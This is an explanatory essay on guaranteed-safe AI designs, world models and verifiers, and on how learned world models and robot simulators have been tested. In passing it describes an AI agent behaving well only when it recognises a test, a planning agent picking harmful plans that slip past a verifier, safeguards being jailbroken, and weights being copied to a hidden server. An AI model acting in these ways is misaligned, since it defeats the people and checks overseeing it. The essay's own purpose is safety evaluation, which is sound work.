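*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such designs with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that the probability of hitting a pedestrian stays below a stated limit. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. In one version, the AI system must supply a proof with each action it proposes, and a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the action can take effect. People could then use a powerful AI system without understanding how it works.

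Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safety measures within a day.

A proof of this kind shows that a conclusion follows from the world model, but not that the world model is right. Suppose a self-driving car comes with a valid proof that it will never hit a pedestrian, but its world model assumes that pedestrians never run. The car is still dangerous because it could hit someone who runs. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to validate the model, just as forecasters have to validate GraphCast.

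Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. A system that took one step a minute would reach 10,000 steps in about a week.

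Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each would provide, from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed). A black-box simulator trained on data, such as GraphCast, is at level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of fundamental physics. Even HRES would not reach level 4, since nobody has derived its cloud formulas from fundamental physics. They think engineers can write adequate models by hand for some controlled settings, such as aircraft control, but may have to use machine learning for systems as complex as the world economy. The environments that are hardest to model are therefore the most likely to get a learned model.

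### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build these tools is a £59 million programme at the UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple set up the programme and ran it for almost three years. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

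ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the part that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the same abilities. In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves £18 million from that part to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

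The first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems controlled by software but let the existing projects finish. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure to build good world models, so they are not evidence that the approach cannot work. They do move the programme to the setting where a world model is easiest to trust, because a programming language can be defined exactly. Ammann still lists climate and weather modelling among possible later uses. For those, she would aim for models that people can inspect, and she suggests that verification might have to check consistency instead of correctness.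 But a consistent forecast can still be wrong. The learned forecasts of Storm Ciarán kept wind and pressure in balance but got the strongest winds wrong.

### Whether the world is too complex to model

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having the complete set of symbolic rules that a proof requires. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter answered that physicists cannot derive even the freezing of water from those laws without consulting experiments along the way. Weather forecasting supports the commenter's point, because modellers still tune their cloud formulas to observations even though the physics of air and water is well known.

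Omohundro's other reply is better. Engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they do not have to verify existing ones. For example, he would have a safety board list the permitted DNA sequences rather than ask a program to decide which ones are dangerous. The proof would then only have to show that a synthesis machine cannot make any other sequence.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the complexity objection in three ways. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible.

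That last argument is weaker than it looks because an AI system could succeed at one dangerous plan with a model that is accurate only about that plan, whereas a verifier needs a model that is accurate about every plan the system might propose. The system's model of the world would also be in its weights, where people cannot audit it. Stating assumptions helps because critics can then challenge them, but an assumption about how a million people will behave is hard to check even when it is explicit.

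### What makes weather checkable

Weather models came to be trusted under conditions that were unusually good for checking them. New outcomes can be observed every day, instruments measure much of the atmosphere, meteorologists agree on which variables matter, and the laws of motion and heat do not change. Learned models can also be compared with strong physics-based models, and the weather does not react to the forecast.

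A forecaster finds out within ten days whether a ten-day forecast was right. Programmers can learn even faster whether a program crashes, but the effects of a business decision or a new law may take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened without it. Learned climate models already lack such quick checks. In half the AIMIP designs, the simulated land cooled when the sea warmed, and there was no record of a warmer world to correct the models.

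Instruments miss a lot of the atmosphere, but a storm behaves the same whether or not anyone measures it. In an open environment, people's intentions and companies' code are private. An engineer can log everything that happens inside one computer system, but not in the systems it connects to. A capable AI agent poses a worse problem because it might recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the main reasons testing alone is not enough.

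Temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at each point in the atmosphere cover most of what a forecaster needs. No comparable list exists for an open environment, and a missing item can be the one that matters. A commenter on Dickson's post imagines a program whose ordinary requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To prove the program harmless, the verifier would need a model of that server and of every other system the program might reach. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification, but nobody knows how to write those down for a program with internet access.

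The equations of motion have not changed since 1979, so a forecast record from one decade is evidence about the next, even though the climate has warmed. In an open environment, people change their laws, prices and habits, and developers replace even completely predictable software with new versions. Powerful AI will also create situations without precedent, so Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will shift.

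Physics-based models give researchers both a benchmark for learned weather models and a way to find their faults. Selz and Craig could tell that tiny errors grew too slowly in Pangu-Weather only because they had ICON to compare it with. No equations for human behaviour are nearly as well tested as the physics in ICON. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a partial substitute at level 2 of their ranking, where researchers check whether a learned world model gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. That would catch a learned model that ignored everything epidemiologists know. But if a learned model merely disagreed with an epidemic model, researchers would have much less reason to side with the epidemic model than meteorologists have to side with HRES over a learned weather model.

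### Forecasts that change what they predict

A hurricane forecast can change how many people die, because people evacuate, but it does not move the hurricane. Forecasts about people often do change the thing they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a mathematical account of this. They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows when someone puts a model with parameters θ into use. In ordinary machine learning D is fixed. Once it depends on θ, there are two different things a developer might want:

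stable model: θₛ has the lowest average error on outcomes drawn from D(θₛ)

optimal model: θₒ makes the average error of θ on outcomes drawn from D(θ) as low as possible

A model is stable if retraining it on the outcomes that its own use produces leaves it unchanged. A stable model can differ from the optimal one, which has the lowest error after accounting for its influence on those outcomes.

Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on a bridge, and some drivers avoid the bridge when the predicted delay is long, so that

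actual delay = 30 − 0.5 × predicted delay

in minutes. Trained on data from before its release, the app predicts 30 minutes, and the actual delay is 15. The developers retrain it on the new data, it predicts 15, and the delay is 22.5. Further rounds bring the prediction close to 20, where prediction and outcome agree. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, the app would never settle, because a prediction of 30 would empty the bridge and a prediction of 0 would fill it again. Perdomo and colleagues prove the general result that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

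Even a stable and accurate model can do harm. For example, a bank might predict that a borrower will probably default and therefore charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The forecast would then look accurate in the bank's records. A weather centre that checks a model against past years does not have this problem, because forecasts did not affect the weather in those years.

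An AI agent that plans with a world model, or searches for plans that will pass a verifier, also changes which of the model's errors matter. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is harmful but the world model rates it as safe, and that these plans look especially rewarding because they break a rule the model leaves out. A plan picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of them. An agent that examines 1,000 plans and chooses the most rewarding one that passes has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one harmful plan and choosing it. The model's accuracy on ordinary plans is the same in both cases, so an ε measured on ordinary situations may be far too low for the situations a capable agent brings about.

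### How many trials a rare failure takes

Dickson thought the advocates of these guarantees were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Someone must then show that harm is at least that rare, which takes a great many trials if they rely on tests alone.

If a system fails with probability p on each of N independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

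(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean trials. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or 82 years at one trial a day. If a single failure occurs along the way, the number rises to about 47,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is weak evidence, because the formula gives a car that averages one failure per million miles a 37% chance of driving its first million without one. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take three million failure-free miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that even this result would no longer hold if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

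Weather seems to offer trials in enormous numbers. The 5,778 stations that Wessel and colleagues used would produce 30,000 daily temperature checks in less than a week. But one heatwave covers hundreds of stations and lasts for days, so a model that gets it wrong fails at many of them together. If every pair of N trials has correlation r, the average over all of them is only as informative as the average of

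N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent ones. With 1,000 stations and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10. The Atlantic hurricane figures for 2025 have the same limitation, because the forecasts describe only a few storms.

This problem is extreme for AI systems because developers run many copies of the same network. A million conversations with identical copies are not a million independent trials if the same unusual request would get past the safeguards of every copy. Attackers also look for such requests, and the formula does not cover inputs they choose.

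Engineers can avoid centuries of testing by combining independent safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 uses, independently, both fail together once in 10,000, and about 300 trials of each without a failure would support that claim. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this method, with examples such as different sensors in a car or several models that screen for malicious requests. It depends on the safeguards failing independently. If some situation that arises once in 1,000 uses defeats both, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, and 300 trials would usually miss it.

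### How far the gap can close

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the best case for world models in AI safety. It accepts most of this and tries to make the environment more like the weather. Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate, but is a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and software. Software already has a good example in the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which programmers have proved correct. It held up when a US defence programme had experts attack systems that used it, including a crewed helicopter.

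Her test would exclude the weather because it is chaotic, yet no learned simulators have a better record than those that forecast weather. Chaos rules out a proof about the weather three weeks from now, but we can still score tomorrow's forecast. In some environments, checking a simulator's predictions may therefore work better than trying to prove them.

Developers can also keep checking a model after they start using it. A runtime monitor compares incoming observations with the world model's predictions, and if they differ too much, it hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup system. In one design that Ammann describes, engineers have to prove only that the backup could still recover over the next couple of steps, not that the main controller is safe indefinitely.

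Short horizons help only if a monitor catches model errors in time for a safe recovery. With ε = 1 in 10,000, a two-step guarantee holds with probability 99.98%, but over 5,000 of them in a row the probability falls back to 37%. If the monitor caught 99% of errors in time, the effective ε would fall to 1 in a million and the guarantee over 10,000 steps would hold with probability 99%. That could work for a power grid, but there is no recovery after someone releases a pathogen or copies an AI system's weights to a hidden server.

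Runtime monitoring is useful even to someone who trusts the guarantee, because the guarantee holds only relative to the model, and monitoring checks the model. One critic, replying to Ammann's post, supported monitoring but objected that nobody who trusted the guarantee would have any use for it. That objection is too strong, but relying on monitoring does mean that much of the assurance comes from observation, as it does for hurricane forecasts.

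*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents revise their world models as they act, along with a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. This could let an agent keep up with a changing environment, but its own mistakes could become training data. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that errors in feedback can persist through updates and that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe.

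Conservative bounds avoid the need for exact predictions. A model can be right every time if it predicts a temperature below 50 degrees, but will usually be slightly wrong if it predicts exactly 43. Dalrymple and colleagues would apply the same idea to people by listing a set of things a person might do and requiring a plan to be safe for all of them. Suppose a pedestrian can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction, and a car needs 2 seconds to pass. The car is safe if nobody is within 6 metres of its path, so the engineers need no theory of what pedestrians want, but this rule would keep the car from ever moving on a crowded street.

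Critics doubt that anyone can find bounds that are both safe and useful outside simple cases. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that predicting the effects of DNA on the body would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that a bound needs much less. A virus that cannot enter a human cell cannot infect anyone, so checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells would be enough. She admits that this is beyond present abilities and would also block some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one way DNA can do harm. There is no similar proposal for persuasion. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would put a sound bound on human psychology, and she offers none in her post beyond keeping such systems away from direct contact with people.

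The remaining idea is to have world models report their own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. They would prefer a method that keeps many possible theories of the environment, weights each by how well it explains the data, and allows an action only if it is safe enough across them. Exact calculation is usually impossible. Approximations can improve with more computing, but more computing does not help if the true explanation is missing from the theories, as it would be for the unknown bug in the database server.

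Weather forecasters have used ensembles for decades and still have to check the reported uncertainty against outcomes. For ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a statistical correction removed most of the surprises in the heat records of 2022, but only because forecasters could fit it to outcomes from earlier years. The operators of an AI system that ran part of a power grid could do the same, since they have sensors throughout the network, well-tested equations for electric current, and millions of customers whose demand averages out. They could not if the system could also email those customers.

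## What tests of learned world models have found

Researchers have mostly tested learned world models on systems much simpler than a power grid, such as balls rolling across a screen or taxis driving through city streets. They know the right answers for these systems, so they can check whether a network that predicts well still does so when something changes.

### Rolling balls

A video generator is a kind of world model because it predicts what a camera will see next. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video generators can learn simple mechanics from video alone. They simulated up to three million short videos of balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell, and trained networks of several sizes from scratch. Each network received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the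 rest.

The largest network's average velocity error on a rolling ball was 0.012 for sizes and speeds within the training range. The measuring method gave an error of 0.010 on the true videos, so the network's predictions were almost perfect. Outside the training range the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger network reliably reduced it.

Kang and colleagues then looked at what the networks were doing instead of applying the law. They trained one network on slow and fast balls, then gave it a ball of medium speed. The network tended to make the ball speed up or slow down to match one of the two groups, although nothing had pushed it. Another network had seen only fast balls, moving in both directions, and it sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. A third was trained on red balls and blue squares. In 1,400 test cases, it turned every blue ball into a square and every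 red square into a ball. The researchers conclude that the networks imitate the nearest training example, matching colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

The networks did better when the training data surrounded the new case. If the researchers left out a block of starting speeds for two colliding balls but trained on speeds all around it, the error inside the block stayed small. In a harder test, each video combined four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. Human judges found 67% of videos of unfamiliar combinations physically implausible when the network had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The larger training set also contained ten times as many videos, so the improvement may have come from quantity as well as variety. But in the test with rolling balls, the networks improved when the researchers filled part of a gap in the speeds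 without adding any videos, so variety can help on its own.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a world without physics, the street map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They turned routes across the map into lists of turns, then trained networks to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far, without giving them the map.

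One network was trained on the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. For new pairs of points, 99% of its routes followed real streets and 97% were the shortest possible. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal.

A model's legal turns are weak evidence that it has learned a correct map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a simple game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

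A stricter test checked whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one such route is legal after the other. On a scale where a true map scores 1, a network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50.

The researchers also forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

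| Chance of a forced turn at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include at least one (1 − 0.99³⁸ = 0.32). About a third of routes failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail. The other network was trained on random walks, which included many unusual positions, and it handled detours far better.

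Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion that these networks lack a proper map. They could read the taxi's position from the internal signals of the network trained on random walks, with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they altered the signal for the taxi's position, the network changed its route to suit the new position. They trace its failures to losing track of the taxi. After at least 60 turns, with the destination still at least 20 turns away, the position signal fades and signals for other intersections interfere with it. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that had produced the faulty map.

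They also explain why so many predicted turns were legal. The network stores two intersections in similar ways if they allow the same turns. When it confuses them, its next turn is often still legal, so a score based on single turns doesn't detect the error.

This analysis covers the network that did best, and the ones trained on shortest routes may have failed for a different reason. The reason matters to a developer because a faulty position tracker is probably easier to repair than a wrong map, though either fault would leave a passenger lost.

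### Orbits without gravity

Kepler accurately predicted the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law that explains them.

They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a network of 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then gave the network a little further training to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

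F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had already worked out the masses and distances should need only a few examples. This one predicted the forces badly. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and it found a different formula for each sample of solar systems. In one of them the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass, and distance did not matter at all. When the researchers instead trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

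Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity. Their version uses ordinary numbers for positions and adds noise during training to stop errors from building up. It also sees only the most recent positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law needs just two of them:

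next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration

According to Liu and colleagues, a network given a long history of a planet's positions fits ellipses, as Kepler did, while one given a short history learns forces. The last two positions give the planet's velocity, and the current one gives its distance to the sun, which determines its acceleration.

Their orbits are simpler than those in the earlier study, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. The remedy also depended on people already knowing that a planet's next move depends only on its recent motion. This is roughly true of air as well, but people act on memories from years ago, so the same assumption would be unsafe in a model of a city.

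### Video generators in 2026

Current video generators learn from large collections of real footage, so the results with rolling balls may not apply to them. The newest benchmarks test these generators directly.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight generators the first frame and a description of 40 small experiments, such as pendulums, melting ice and magnets moving through coils. They made 1,280 videos and measured the physics in them. A video has no ruler and no reliable clock, so they chose quantities in which the unknown scale cancels. A ball thrown at 45 degrees at speed v, with gravity g, reaches height H and lands at distance R:

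H = v² / 4g and R = v² / g, so H / R = 1/4

The researchers can check this ratio in pixels without knowing the speed or the strength of gravity. Similarly, two pendulums of equal length should swing in step even if one weight is heavier.

The best of the eight generators tested scored 57.76 out of 100. Physics counts for 85% of the score and visual consistency for the rest, so the score is not the share of videos that were correct. A video with poor consistency gets no credit for physics. A generator with perfect consistency would have reached 57.76 with a physics score of about 50. The measurements agreed with human judges better than a direct rating by an AI model did. The test did not include Google's or OpenAI's generators, so the best current systems may do better.

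In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well video generators predict chains of events in which one object knocks into another and sets off a third. They simulated 50 scenes with 954 solid objects and had nine openly available generators continue each scene from its first frame. They scored each generated video against the simulation by dividing the area where both showed movement by the area where either did, so 1 means perfect agreement. The average score was 0.194. When the movement also had to occur at the right moment, the average fell to 0.043, and the best generator scored 0.080.

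These low scores partly result from the method. A domino that falls half a second late is penalized twice, like a misplaced storm in a weather forecast. A single frame also cannot show how slippery a surface is. The researchers gave the generators fuller descriptions of what should happen, which helped them show the right events but did much less to improve how those events unfolded.

In the test most relevant to safety, Li and colleagues changed one thing in a scene by removing, moving or resizing an object or altering its mass. A good world model would change everything that depends on the object and leave the rest alone. The generators did poorly on both counts, and most of the failures that the researchers examined closely were more basic, with objects that did not persist or events that never happened.

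In the *Physion-Eval* benchmark (2026), generators produced convincing flames and sunsets but not convincing collisions or irreversible changes. A dropped plate, for example, could land intact. The *Apple-π* benchmark (2026) found that generators did worse when several physical laws acted in turn, because each stage has to start from the result of the one before. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

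*VGI-Bench* (2026) found that when video generators had to show a goal being reached, they sometimes produced videos that violated physical cause and effect. In one video, a laptop's lid tilts up but the cup lying on it stays where it is. This is the most worrying result for an AI system that checks its own plans, because the generator might show a plan working when it would fail in reality.

### Testing robots in a generated world

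Robot developers have a more practical use for these generators. A general-purpose robot must handle a huge range of objects and instructions, and trying them all on hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous. Physics-based simulations need a digital copy of every object, and bags, liquids and human hands are hard to simulate.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind used the company's video generator Veo 2 as the simulator. The team trained it further on recordings of robots to generate what four cameras would see, given their current views and a planned series of robot movements. The policy, the network that controls the robot, then chooses its next movements from the generated images. Each test lasts eight seconds, and a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

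The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. They tested each version on the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the simulator and in reality. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. One likely reason is that the simulator handles contact with small objects badly. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

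The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = average over policies i of the largest |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| among the policies j that the simulator puts in the wrong order with i

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how well a simulator ranks policies. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in real success rate, then averages these differences across all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real trials and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 40%. The simulator has swapped the last two, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. If it had predicted 50%, 30% and 20%, the MMRV would be a perfect 0, even though every prediction would be 30 points too low. MMRV therefore suits a developer choosing between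 policies, but it doesn't show whether the chosen policy is good enough.

The team also tested unfamiliar conditions by using an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. It then built the same scenes in reality. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would do the most harm and the soft toys the least. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but that correlation covers only four kinds of change, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach one that high about 7% of the time. The evidence across five policies is better, with predictions that also followed the real results, most clearly for backgrounds and soft toys. With new objects, all the policies did so badly that there was little difference between them to predict.

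To look for dangerous behaviour, the team generated scenes containing a hazard and paired them with ambiguous instructions. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, it closed the lid on the scissors. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

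These confirmations show that the simulator can find real dangers, but not how many it misses. Suppose it flagged 10 scenes out of 200 and all 10 proved dangerous in reality. If 5 of the other 190 were also dangerous, it would have missed a third of the dangerous scenes, and the only way to find out would be to test scenes it had rated safe. The team reports no rate of misses or false alarms.

A simulator that produces too many failures can still make a robot look safer than it is. If the simulated gripper drops a knife that the real one would hold, the simulated robot fails its task and never reaches the point where it might cut someone.

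Google DeepMind built the policies, the simulator, the image editor and the model that selected the dangerous scenes. It also ran more than 1,600 real trials to check the simulator's predictions and published examples of the simulator's errors, which makes the results more credible. A test by another laboratory, on robots whose movements were not in the simulator's training data, would show whether the results hold more widely. The paper mentions two earlier systems, WorldGym and Ctrl-World, that predicted success on tasks close to their training data.

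For driving, the team cites GAIA-3, a learned world model from the British company Wayve, as a similar use of edited scenes to test safety, but does not compare its simulated drives with real ones. According to the same paper, traditional driving simulators have predicted real performance better than robot simulators have. A learned driving simulator would be harder to get right than the robot's, because it would also have to predict how other drivers respond to the car.

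### Comparison with weather models

The taxi and orbit networks predicted accurately, but as in the tests of simulated convection, this did not show how they would respond to change. The rolling-ball networks handled gaps that the training data surrounded, much as GraphCast and AIFS handled the record-breaking Dubai rain. They did badly on speeds outside the range they trained on, as FourCastNet did on the strongest cyclones when those were left out of its training data.

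Deliberately varied training data helped. Training on random walks made a neural network for taxi navigation robust to detours, and training on simulations with random changes in carbon dioxide improved the climate model ACE2. In both cases, researchers could generate as many variations as they wanted from a map or a simulator. A robotics laboratory can also vary its scenes, but nobody can vary an economy this way.

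The weather model GraphCast lost only 0.03% of its dry air in ten days, whereas video generators can lose a whole object within seconds. Weather models receive estimates of pressure, temperature and wind, while video generators have to infer the state of the world from pictures, which sometimes do not contain enough information to determine it. Kang and colleagues found that their networks could not determine whether a ball would fit through a gap when the two differed in size by about one pixel.

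Robot developers also lack a benchmark as strong as HRES. They use video generators for the scenes that physics-based simulators handle worst, so they have little except the real robot to check the generators against where they are most useful. Developers can reduce the risk by building in known physical laws. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that generators trained this way tend to obey those laws better, which matches experience with hybrid weather and climate models.

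Errors in how a simulator responds to change also matter more for robots than for temperature forecasts, which people can use for years without asking what would happen if the sea were cooler. A robot changes its surroundings with every movement, so its simulator has to predict the effects correctly from the first second. Veo's correct rankings of the robot policies are good evidence that it does this well enough to compare policies over eight seconds.

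### The record that a robot simulator would need

A simulator would need a record of predictions made before the real trials, scored by someone other than its developer, as the National Hurricane Center scores hurricane forecasts. The record would have to be much larger than the one for Veo. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, then 80 trials will usually put the measured rate within about 11 points of it:

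1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) = 0.11

That is enough to separate a good policy from a poor one. Showing that a simulator's absolute predictions are right to within 2 points would take about 2,400 real trials of each policy. At eight seconds each, those trials would take just over five hours of robot time per policy, not counting the time to reset the scene.

The record would also need matched pairs of trials that make the same change, such as a heavier box, in the simulator and in reality. A scorer could compare the two effects, as Li and colleagues did with simulated scenes. For dangerous behaviour, the scorer would test a random sample of the scenes the simulator had rated safe as well as those it had flagged as dangerous. By the usual calculation for rare failures, a simulator would have to catch about 60 independent cases of real danger without missing one to show, with 95% confidence, that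 it misses fewer than 5%. Each new version would need at least part of this record again.

The easiest place to build such a record is probably a fenced-off robot station in a warehouse or factory, where an arm moves known goods between bins. Each pick takes seconds, so the robot can attempt thousands a day while cameras record the results. A dropped box costs little. The operator controls the lighting and stock and can vary both, and there are no people inside the fence to react to the robot. Physics-based simulators handle rigid boxes well enough to serve as a comparison.

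Self-driving companies have much more data, but serious crashes are rare. A home robot would meet new objects every day, and children.

Even at the warehouse station, the operator could first trust the simulator for the use that the Veo results already support, which is choosing which of several new policies to try on the real arm. A wrong choice there would waste an afternoon. If the simulator's absolute predictions proved accurate over many months and several changes of stock, the operator could reasonably skip some of the real trials. Before using it to decide whether a person may step inside the fence while the arm is moving, the operator would need a record of the dangers it had caught and missed, from trials done with props.
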